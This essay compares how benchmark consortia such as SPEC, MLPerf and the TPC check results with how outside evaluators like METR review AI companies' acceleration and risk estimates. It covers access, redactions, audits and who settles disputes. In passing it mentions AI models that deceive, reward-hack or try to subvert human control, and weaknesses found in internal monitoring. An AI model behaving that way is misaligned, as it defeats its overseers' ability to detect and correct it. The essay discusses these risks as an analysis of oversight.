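MLPerf entrants upload their results, code and logs by a common deadline. A program then checks that the files are complete, the logs are consistent, and the system reached the required accuracy.

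MLPerf's inference benchmarks, which measure how fast a system answers queries with a trained model, require compliance runs. One compares a system's answers in the speed test with its answers in the accuracy test. Without this check, an entrant could use a fast, less accurate version of the model for the speed test and a slower, more accurate one for the accuracy test. Another run sends the same query repeatedly. If the system becomes much faster, it is probably reusing stored answers instead of computing them.

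After the deadline, entrants can read one another's submissions and file objections. Publication follows about five weeks after the deadline. As at SPEC, members cover most of the cost through dues and staff time. The reviewers are unusually well informed because they have just spent months tuning the same models for their own machines.

MLPerf also has a few inference submissions audited in each round, including one picked at random. The auditor must have no conflict of interest and gets software, documents and access to the machine under a confidentiality agreement. In a round with 20 entrants, each would have a 5% chance of being picked for the random audit. Over ten such rounds, an entrant's chance of being picked at least once would be 40%, which may be enough to deter one that cares about its reputation. The compliance runs work every time, but only against tricks that somebody has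 already thought of.

### The TPC's certified auditors

For a TPC-C result, the vendor hires and pays an auditor whom the TPC has certified. The auditor may not profit from the outcome beyond the fee, and may not have advised the vendor on performance for the same test. The audit covers the size and contents of the database, the mix of transactions, the response times, the price list, and whether the system keeps its data intact after a failure. The vendor can announce the result only after the auditor signs a letter approving it, and other TPC members then have 60 days to challenge it.

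An auditor who depends on vendors for work has a reason to be lenient. Certification helps because an auditor who approves bad results can lose the right to audit for anyone, which is worse than losing one client. Rival members also read the full disclosure report, so a careless audit is likely to embarrass the auditor.

But an auditor can only check a result against the specification, so Oracle's discrete transactions would have passed an audit before the TPC banned benchmark specials.

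### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside review of AI companies began with much weaker arrangements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR read the report with and without redactions, interviewed employees, and asked Anthropic to fill in an "assurance checklist" confirming facts that METR's judgment would depend on. Anthropic corrected many problems during the review. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

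This is similar to SPEC's review, in which members can get a result corrected before publication. Like SPEC, METR had to assume that the tester was honest, and it acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. Unlike with SPEC, nobody could buy Anthropic's internal records and check them later.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could also veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions while it checked the text. That is reassuring about this review, but vetoed reviews never appear, so readers can't tell from published reviews how often a company uses its veto.

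Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

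Working inside the company matters because many risks arise before outsiders get access to a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, external evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. This is especially inadequate for measuring acceleration, because a model can speed up a laboratory's research for months before it is released. Tests of the model alone also cannot show how much of the laboratory's progress came from new staff or more chips.

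The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw for its acceleration assessment. The list includes data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

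This access exposed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with the private version could have noticed the difference. At SPEC, by contrast, any reader can compare a vendor's headline with the full result.

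METR did less than a TPC auditor in one respect. According to Brinsa, its staff studied records and interviewed employees, but neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models. So METR didn't rerun the benchmarks behind its estimate. If Anthropic's staff had tested new models with better software than they used on old ones, METR would have had to find this in the records.

Rerunning a random sample would also be sensible. If 5% of the scores contained unrelated errors, a sample of 14 would miss all of them about half the time, and METR would need to rerun 59 to bring that chance down to 5%. An error that affects every old model would be much easier to find, because even a few reruns would all come out higher than the recorded scores.

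### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but not which obstacles it considered or why it dismissed them.

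METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether any finding depended significantly on them. It used that right at the top of its report and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

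In its 2025 review, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria:

- how much the company removed and what kind of information it was
- whether the company's public reasons were convincing
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

Those redactions did well because they were small, Anthropic marked each one in the text, and only the details about how much more computing power had gone into newer models were important to METR's assessment. The November 2026 redactions do much worse on the first and last criteria because they cover most of the best evidence. On the second criterion, METR relayed Anthropic's reason but, by Brinsa's account, didn't endorse it.

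Counting redactions can also understate how much is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR says it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, which the report only summarized. If a company leaves data out of the first draft, it has nothing to redact later. An evaluator should list the evidence a conclusion depends on and say how much of it the public can see.

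### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would also give outside evaluators "employee-level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the four organizations, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access "is not comparable to" an employee's.

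Each assessor examines a different subject. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of several of the agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months.

| Assessor | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
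| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | It may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

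None of these projects measures acceleration. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so the pilot won't produce an outside figure to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessors also provide for disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

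The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for an acceleration assessment. As Mowshowitz explains in his article on METR's report, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and METR could not have published them under Transluce's terms.

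Apollo's rule about employees' statements is easier to defend. An employee may misremember a figure or speak loosely, and a formal confirmation puts the company on record. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient remark out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

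### What evaluators need from companies

METR depends on the companies it evaluates for access, though it doesn't need their fees. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes how the need for access affected its work. METR let participating companies withdraw silently and pushed back on redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these choices, but all of them favour the companies.

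Vendors pay their own TPC auditors, but they can't publish a TPC-C result without an audit. A vendor that finds one auditor too strict has to hire another whom the TPC has certified. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator can invite a friendlier one, or skip outside assessment where no law or commitment requires it. Evaluators would probably be freer to criticize if companies had to have an outside assessment and a body other than the company decided who was qualified to do it.

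Business interests can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but readers of an assessment should know if the company under review has recently tried to buy the assessor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", and Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

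### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

Outsiders can repeat a SPEC test, but only parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Trend line through the published scores | Anyone who copies the numbers from METR's graph |
| Scores of released models | Outsiders with the same tests and enough money to run them |
| Scores of unreleased models | METR saw the records, but only Anthropic can rerun the tests |
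| Growth in training compute | METR, from Anthropic's records |
| Redacted evidence | METR and Anthropic |

Outsiders did check the first of these. For example, dprkay redrew the graph with both a jump and a change in slope. But the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends largely on the last three rows.

Waiting for the evidence to become public doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic may release a model months after its staff began using it, or never. It could also retire the older models that an outsider would need for comparison. Outsiders also can't go back and observe how Anthropic's researchers worked in October 2026, whereas they could still test a vendor's server two years later.

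Rival AI companies would find it difficult to review each other's evidence in confidence, although there are partial precedents. MLPerf's auditors already see private material under confidentiality agreements, and SPEC has procedures for handling confidential information and complying with antitrust law. But a vendor at SPEC mostly reveals how it tuned a product that is about to go on sale, whereas an AI company would be revealing how to build the next product faster. Even an honest reviewer from a rival company couldn't forget this on returning to work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also notes that it is very hard, socially and legally, for competitors to share detailed information in private.

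Review delays also matter more for AI than for processors. Two weeks make little difference to a processor that will be on sale for years. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on November 5, but its verdict concerned the models of July 15, almost four months earlier. METR estimates that AI time horizons double in about that time. Anthropic might therefore have far exceeded its threshold before anyone outside the company said so. An evaluator already working inside the company can shorten the delay, which is a good argument for permanent access instead of a new agreement for each report.

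### The companies' case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The argument for redaction is strongest for methods. Suppose the redacted evidence showed that one way of using AI agents had doubled the pace of training research. Rivals could copy it within weeks, so publishing it in the name of safety would speed up the process that the safety policies are meant to guard against. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such a method secret, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

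The case for secrecy is weaker for quantities. Anthropic could say that its training compute grew by "between two and three times" without saying how many chips it has. Yet even a rough figure can help a competitor. If compute barely grew while progress doubled, rivals would learn that the gains came from something else and start looking for it. Evidence about how much AI speeds up research can't be cleanly separated from evidence about how it does so, and the public can't judge where Anthropic drew the line without seeing what it withheld.

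Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Her first reason is that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work through public documents. For acceleration, this reason counts against publishing, and so supports Anthropic, because the same documents would teach competitors how to speed up. Her other two reasons are stronger. Scientists outside the industry can contribute only if they know the facts, and published evidence lets people judge how good the evaluators are.

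Delayed publication might satisfy both sides to some extent. Anthropic could give METR a file of the redacted evidence and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal the contents. When Anthropic released the file a year or two later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the file hadn't been changed. This wouldn't help a government that has to decide now, but METR and Anthropic would know that outsiders would eventually check their reasoning. If Anthropic objects that some methods will still be valuable in two years, it could withhold those and release the rest.

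### Confidential auditors

An auditor from outside the industry could see everything and publish only a verdict, and would have no competing product to improve with what it learned. The TPC's auditors work in roughly this way, but they have a long specification to check a result against. Cotra thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that outside groups should concentrate on producing evidence.

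Some claims about acceleration could be made precise enough to audit. A company might state that its index scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the past year as in a named earlier period, using a listed set of models and a published program. An auditor could confirm that the list was complete, that the scores matched the original logs, and that the program gave 1.9. The auditor couldn't confirm in the same way that AI caused 80% of the increase, because there is no agreed procedure for calculating that share. A signed verdict on that claim would only be an expert opinion, but readers might mistake it for an audit.

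### Sealed tasks

A third party could write held-out tasks and run the tests itself, to avoid relying on the company's own scores. It would publish a hash of the tasks before the company fixed the model and scaffold, so that anyone could later confirm that the tasks hadn't changed. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

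Sealed tasks would be particularly useful for comparing old and new models under the same conditions. Suppose a company's records show that three models, released six months apart, scored 40, 50 and 70 points. The second gain is twice the first, which looks like a twofold acceleration. If the third party tests all three with the same modern scaffold and gets 44, 58 and 70, the gains are 14 and 12, so the comparison no longer shows an acceleration. Companies would have to keep their old models usable for such tests.

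A leading model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could record sealed tasks as the model receives them. The tester would therefore need a protected environment inside the company, or would have to use each set of tasks only once. Because sealed tasks measure what models can do, they would improve the estimate of how fast models are getting better but do little to explain why.

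### A second evaluator

METR's judgment about the redacted evidence would be more convincing if another group had seen the same material and reached its own conclusion before reading METR's. According to Brinsa, the METR team wasn't unanimous about its main estimate, so another competent group might well have given a different one.

How much a second evaluator helps depends on who chooses the evidence. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious error in the material it sees, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if half of all serious errors lie in material the company shows to no one, one evaluator would miss 60% of them and two would still miss 52%. The second evaluator should therefore be able to request evidence itself and report publicly when the company refuses, as Transluce can.

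Each additional evaluator also gives secrets another way to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A company could reduce this risk by having the second group work on its premises, on its machines, for a few weeks. Short visits can be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

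The second reader could also be someone with authority over the company. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organization under review. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress has less technical expertise than METR, but it can demand documents that an evaluator can only request.

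## Disputes, sanctions and who decides

When reviewers miss a problem, a benchmark's owner has to deal with results that are already public. SPEC had to do this in early 2024, after it ruled that Intel had tuned a compiler too narrowly to one program in SPEC's 2017 processor suites. The compiler had affected thousands of results from many companies.

### The Intel ruling

The program, xalancbmk, uses a stylesheet to convert XML documents into other formats. SPEC's *623.xalancbmk_s* lists the changes SPEC made to turn the software into a benchmark, including fixes that let it read a 100 MB test file. Xalancbmk is one of ten integer programs. Its "speed" version measures how quickly a machine finishes one job, and its "rate" version measures how much work the machine completes while running many copies.

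SPEC ruled that the compiler sped up this program "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", through a change that would help few other programs. SPEC's note doesn't describe the change, so outsiders can't judge how narrow it was.

TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes an estimate by the Linux news site Phoronix that the change could raise the overall speed score by 9% and the rate score by about 4%. Each overall score is a geometric mean of ten ratios, so for xalancbmk alone to produce these gains, it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10) in the speed test and about 1.5 times as fast in the rate test.

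SPEC's own records allow a rough check of the rate figure. In May 2022, the manufacturer xFusion tested an eight-processor server with an older compiler, and SPEC (2022) attached no note to the result. The server's ratio for xalancbmk was 1.3 times the average of the other nine programs. In March 2023, xFusion tested a smaller server with an affected compiler, and that server's ratio for xalancbmk was 1.7 times the average of the others. If the compiler caused the whole difference, it made xalancbmk about 1.3 times as fast and raised the overall score by 2.6%. That is less than Phoronix's 4%, but the comparison is crude because the two servers had different processors.

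ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two more closely matched Intel processors. The newer one, which has slightly higher clock speeds, beats its predecessor on nine of the ten programs. It loses clearly on xalancbmk, where only the older machine's result benefited from the tuned compiler.

At least 22 months passed between Intel building a compiler with the optimization and SPEC ruling against it. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* lists the affected compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0. Intel built version 2022.1 in March 2022, and SPEC's annotated page for the smaller xFusion server dates from January 29, 2024. In that time, more than 2,600 affected results passed SPEC's review, including one from as late as August 2023, SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023).

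By then Intel had removed the optimization. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC had found the problem much earlier and discussed it privately before adding the notes. That would fit the dates, but SPEC hasn't confirmed it, and neither SPEC nor Intel immediately answered TechRadar's questions.

### Why SPEC kept the results

SPEC added the note, refused to publish any more results that used the optimization, and left the old ones in its database "for historical reference". The xFusion server still has its overall score of 282, although several headlines called the results invalid.

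Under SPEC's procedures, when a published result breaks the rules, the committee should replace every score on the page with "NC", for non-compliant, and add a heading that gives the reasons. The company may add a text, subject to the committee's approval, about how it has fixed the problem. SPEC never removes a published page, because it wants to preserve the history. The pages described above are still online in line with that policy, but they also still show their scores, contrary to the procedures.

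One likely reason is that the companies named on the results had done nothing wrong. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and xFusion had used a compiler that Intel supplied to its customers, and they had no easy way of knowing what it did with one program. Marking all the results "NC" would have punished them for what the compiler did. But SPEC's note refers only to "the compiler used for this result" and doesn't name Intel, so the company responsible suffered mainly from bad press.

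SPEC could have made the note more useful by estimating a corrected score. If xalancbmk had run at 1.3 times the average of the other programs on the smaller xFusion server, as it did on the older one, the overall score would have been about 275 instead of 282. That difference would matter to a buyer comparing the server with a rival's that scored 279, because it would reverse their ranking.

Keeping and annotating disputed results is the right approach for acceleration estimates, which always compare new scores with old ones. If an evaluator deleted a company's flawed scores from 2025, nobody could recalculate the acceleration in 2027. The 22-month delay, however, is too long to copy. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double about six times in that period, and the ruling would concern models that nobody used any more.

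### From a committee vote to an appeal

Most disputes at SPEC start before publication. If reviewers can't settle their doubts about a result, someone proposes that it is non-compliant, and the committee votes. The company can then withdraw the result or take it to the steering committee, which reviews it again under "the letter and spirit" of the rules. If the company loses there, it can appeal to SPEC's board.

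The committee votes on whether to reject a result, but on appeal the steering committee votes on whether to accept it. Acceptance requires more than two thirds of the votes, or seven if nine members vote. Committees can choose between this threshold and a simple majority when voting on rejection. In a committee of nine that uses the stricter rule, three members can block the rejection of a doubtful result, whereas three members of a nine-member steering committee can block its acceptance.

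Anyone who sets up a panel to judge acceleration estimates will have to make the same choice about the default outcome when there is no two-thirds majority. That choice could easily matter more than who sits on the panel. The evidence is so uncertain that two thirds of the panel may never agree on whether a company's estimate is right, in which case the default would apply most of the time.

SPEC also lets any member demand the full details of a score that a company has published elsewhere without a review. The company has ten working days to supply them. The details become public immediately, and competitors may use them in their advertising. In SPEC's invented example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and a rival then points out that this took 50 chips, while the rival's own machine scored 999 with 25.

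An AI company that tells investors its research has doubled in speed could face a similar demand to publish the baseline period, the list of models and the calculation within ten working days. If any of these details would help competitors, the company could give them to an evaluator instead.

### MLPerf's entrants as judges

Each MLPerf entrant must review at least one other entrant's submission. An objection must name the company making it and cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If every company that backed an objection removes its name before the filing deadline, the objection lapses.

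Under a May 2024 version of MLPerf's rules, the review committee tries to reach "grudging consensus". If that fails, the entrants vote, with one vote per organization. Ties go to committee chairs who haven't submitted anything and, as a last resort, to a random number generator. The committee can let an error stand if it changes performance by less than 2% in total and the entrant promises to fix it next time.

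MLPerf lets entrants vote on objections to their own submissions. It calls this a "balance of interests" and defends it as practical because competitors sit on the same committee. One self-interested vote rarely changes the outcome among twenty entrants, but it would do so much more often if the only entrants were the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI models.

MLPerf's most drastic power is that two thirds of the entrants, rounded up, can vote to depart from the written rules or exclude a submission, for example because they consider it deceptive. An accused company needs fewer allies to block exclusion when there are few entrants. With twenty entrants, exclusion takes 14 votes, so the company needs six allies to block it. With five, exclusion takes four votes, so it needs only one.

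MLPerf's decisions don't set precedents. A decision applies in later rounds only if someone gets it written into the rules. This stops a hurried compromise from binding everyone for years, and it keeps the rules in one document. But the committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, so it could treat two entrants differently for the same thing in different years without any outsider noticing. For acceleration estimates, it would be better to publish each decision with its reasons and still leave later panels free to decide otherwise.

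After results are published, any MLCommons member can object to one if fixing the problem would reduce the measured performance by more than 5%. At least four committee chairs screen the objection. If they accept it, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a report of about a page, which includes the accused company's answer. So MLPerf does avoid conflicts of interest once the pressure of the submission round is over.

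### The TPC's challenges and fines

When a TPC member challenges a published result, the TPC's Technical Advisory Board examines the complaint and makes a recommendation, and the full council of members decides. The auditor who approved the result has no say in the decision. This is sensible because a successful challenge also reflects badly on the audit.

The TPC can also fine members. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for newspaper advertisements claiming that Oracle's database on Sun hardware would beat IBM's TPC-C result, and told Oracle to withdraw them. Oracle had not yet published a result to support the claim. The public reprimand probably hurt Oracle more than the fine, which it could easily afford.

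### Who may quote a score

Oracle's offence was a claim about a result, and the consortia have as many rules about claims as about tests. Their main legal tool is the trademark. Anyone may state a fact about an MLPerf score, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* set conditions for using the name. A company that didn't submit its result for review must put the word "unverified" next to every score and add that MLCommons hasn't verified it. Any comparison must state differences in version, division and number of chips. Companies may combine several MLPerf scores into one of their own, but they can't present the combined score as official.

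When MLCommons reports a violation to a company, the company has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also demand a public correction, publish a statement of its own or ban the company from future submissions. If a company keeps breaking the rules, MLCommons can permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

SPEC has similar rules. Companies may compare SPEC scores only with other SPEC scores and must state the basis for the comparison. For its 2026 processor suites, SPEC allows labelled estimates of performance but bans estimates of energy use. BAPCo, a consortium that makes benchmarks for personal computers, lets a company estimate that one system is 15% faster than another on SYSmark 25, but doesn't let it publish an estimated score for either system.

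BAPCo's rule would be a poor fit for acceleration, because a ratio without the scores behind it is exactly what outsiders can't check.

The label on an acceleration estimate should describe how thoroughly the estimate has been checked. "Verified" alone would be too vague. SPEC, for example, does not guarantee that the data are accurate even in results that have passed its review, and it leaves the responsibility with the submitter. For METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, the label might read: "1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. METR examined company records but did not rerun the tests." Anthropic's August statement that the acceleration had not reached a factor of 2 would have carried the label "company estimate, not yet reviewed".

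Trademark control has two weaknesses here. Nobody owns the phrase "twice as fast", so a company that dislikes the conditions can make the same claim without using the protected name. More importantly, trademarks only govern what companies choose to say. A chip maker has to quote a score to profit from it, which lets the consortium intervene. But an AI company that would rather not know how close it is to its threshold can stay silent. Trademark rules can't make it publish an estimate, so somebody needs the power to demand one.

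### Bodies that already exist

Several organizations already do part of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, helps its members share safety practices, but it doesn't rule on disputed results.

MLCommons has the most relevant experience running a benchmark. Since December 2024 it has published AILuminate, which grades chatbots by how often they give harmful answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime and child exploitation. It keeps about half of the roughly 24,000 test prompts secret and grades most systems by comparison with reference models. AILuminate shows that companies, academics and other groups can agree on a safety test and keep its questions confidential. But it is weak evidence about whether they would police each other's acceleration estimates. A good AILuminate grade helps sell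 a chatbot, so companies lose when a rival gets one it doesn't deserve, just as chip makers do.

The AI Evaluator Forum brings together independent evaluators, including METR and Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. If enough evaluators refuse to work on worse terms, the standard could stop companies from playing them off against each other. AEF-1 doesn't specify how to calculate acceleration or who settles disputes about it.

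Government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, test models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models.

### Comparing the candidates

| | Expertise | Funding | Independence | Access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' consortium | Best knowledge of AI research | Members' dues | Weak | Each member has its own records | Over members only, by contract |
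| Evaluators under a common standard | Strong, but few people | Mostly donations | Fairly strong, but they need access | By agreement | None |
| CAISI | Strong on testing models | US government | Depends on the administration | Mostly by agreement | None of its own |
| AISI | Strong on testing models | UK government | Depends on the government | By agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | Can bring in outside experts | EU budget | Independent of developers, open to political pressure | Can demand it by law | Fines and restrictions |

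Good rules on scaffolds or training data need advice from developers, who know best how AI research works and where the errors in an estimate are likely to be. But this doesn't mean developers should vote on whether a particular company broke a rule.

Evaluators are fairly independent, although worry about AI risk may push their estimates up and their need for access may push them down. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out. A common standard would help if it required evaluators to commit to a method before seeing the data and to publish the full range of their analyses, as METR did.

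Government bodies can handle secrets, and AI companies can't take away their funding. But their priorities change with the politicians in charge. The UK AI Safety Institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute that June, with a new emphasis on standards, innovation and national security. Both institutes still do serious technical work, but a company that objected to a ruling might also lobby a minister, which it can't do with METR.

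CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with it, even though CAISI has no legal power of its own to demand their research records. Such informal pressure can get an evaluator access, but it is a bad basis for settling disputes, because a company can't appeal a request it was nominally free to refuse.

Only the AI Office has the clear legal powers needed. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to begin in August 2026.

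Even so, the AI Office may not be able to use them for acceleration. The Act's duties concern models that companies place on the European market, and it is uncertain how far they cover a model that a laboratory in California uses only for its own research. Acceleration also depends on more than any one model. The AI Office could ask what a model can do, but might struggle to justify asking for records of hiring or of the computing power a company used for experiments two years ago.

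### The objection from shared interests

The case for a developers' consortium rests on the success of SPEC and the TPC, and their success depended on rivalry. When one chip maker inflates its score, it takes sales from the others, so they have a reason to expose the inflation. AI developers that face similar acceleration thresholds, by contrast, may all prefer low estimates. Each might then overlook a rival's low estimate in the hope of the same favour later, or help write rules that lower everyone's estimates.

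This is a serious objection, but it treats all errors alike. Suppose company A discovers that company B's estimate is too low. If A exposes the error, B may have to adopt expensive safeguards and slow down, which helps A. The danger for A is that the same correction will raise its own estimate. A gains from speaking up if

g > p × c

where *g* is what A gains from B's delay, *c* is what it would cost A to cross its own threshold, and *p* is the chance that the correction makes A cross it too. If *g* is 10 and *c* is 30, A should speak up as long as *p* is less than one third.

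*p* is close to zero for an error that only B makes, such as leaving its best model out of the calculation. Rivalry should then work much as it does at SPEC, if A can see enough of B's evidence to find the error. But when the error is in a shared method, *p* is close to one. If every developer tests its models with a budget too small to show what they can do, none has a reason to complain. So a consortium of developers could be trusted more to check one another's arithmetic than to choose the method.

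The Intel case suggests that computer makers have the same problem. The optimization raised the scores of every company that sold servers with the affected Intel processors, and many of these companies judged one another's results. ServeTheHome saw no AMD results among those flagged, so companies selling AMD machines had a motive to object, but large manufacturers such as Dell and HPE sell both kinds. Many reviewers therefore had no commercial reason to look for the optimization. Nothing published shows that shared interests delayed the ruling, and the optimization may just have been hard to spot.

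Developers' interests also differ more than the objection assumes. Some have no acceleration threshold, or one with milder consequences, and some may care more about impressing investors. A company that has already crossed its threshold, as Anthropic has, would like its competitors to cross theirs too. These differences make developers less likely to act together, but they are a weak safeguard because a law that gave every developer the same threshold could remove them.

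### Outside votes and rewards

The usual remedy is to give votes to people who don't work for developers. Adding one or two academics to a committee of developers would make the committee look more respectable without changing any result. If five developers vote together, outsiders need at least six seats to win under a simple majority and at least ten under MLPerf's two-thirds rule.

Outside members also need time and money. SPEC recommends that a committee member contribute at least 48 hours of work a month to keep its vote. A university can rarely spare an expert for that long without payment, so the seats may go to people with sponsors. Developers could pay into a common fund that an independent board distributes, which is better than letting each developer choose whom to sponsor.

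A simpler solution is to take away the developers' votes in disputes. They could still file objections, give evidence and comment on a draft ruling, but a small panel of outsiders would decide. MLPerf already has an investigator without conflicts of interest look into complaints about published results, although its chairs make the decision.

Another option is to reward people for finding errors, but paying the developers wouldn't achieve much. With the numbers above and an error that affects everyone, a reward would have to exceed 20, or two thirds of the cost of crossing the threshold, before a developer would report the error. For a developer facing months of delay, that could be an enormous sum. It would be more effective to reward people who don't bear that cost, such as outside researchers and the developers' own employees.

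A reward for finding errors should be the same size whether the estimate was too high or too low. If an organization paid only for evidence that an estimate was too low, it would get plenty of that evidence and none that the estimate was too high. The organization should also pay only for factual mistakes, such as a wrong score, a missing model or a bug in the code that fits the trend. Reasonable methods give such different estimates that otherwise anyone could claim a reward just by choosing another method.

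Employees see the evidence that companies redact, but if they disclose it, they risk losing their jobs and possibly being sued. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A deliberately low acceleration estimate in a risk report might count as such a statement, but a company could defend almost any figure within METR's range as an honest reading of uncertain data.

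### Antitrust limits

Rivals who meet to set standards have to be careful about competition law. SPEC tells its members to avoid discussing prices, the validity or cost of patents, and lawsuits. Developers who compare acceleration estimates would be tempted to discuss more sensitive matters, because the natural explanation for a sudden change of pace is a new model, a new method or a large order of chips. Competitors shouldn't tell one another their plans for any of these.

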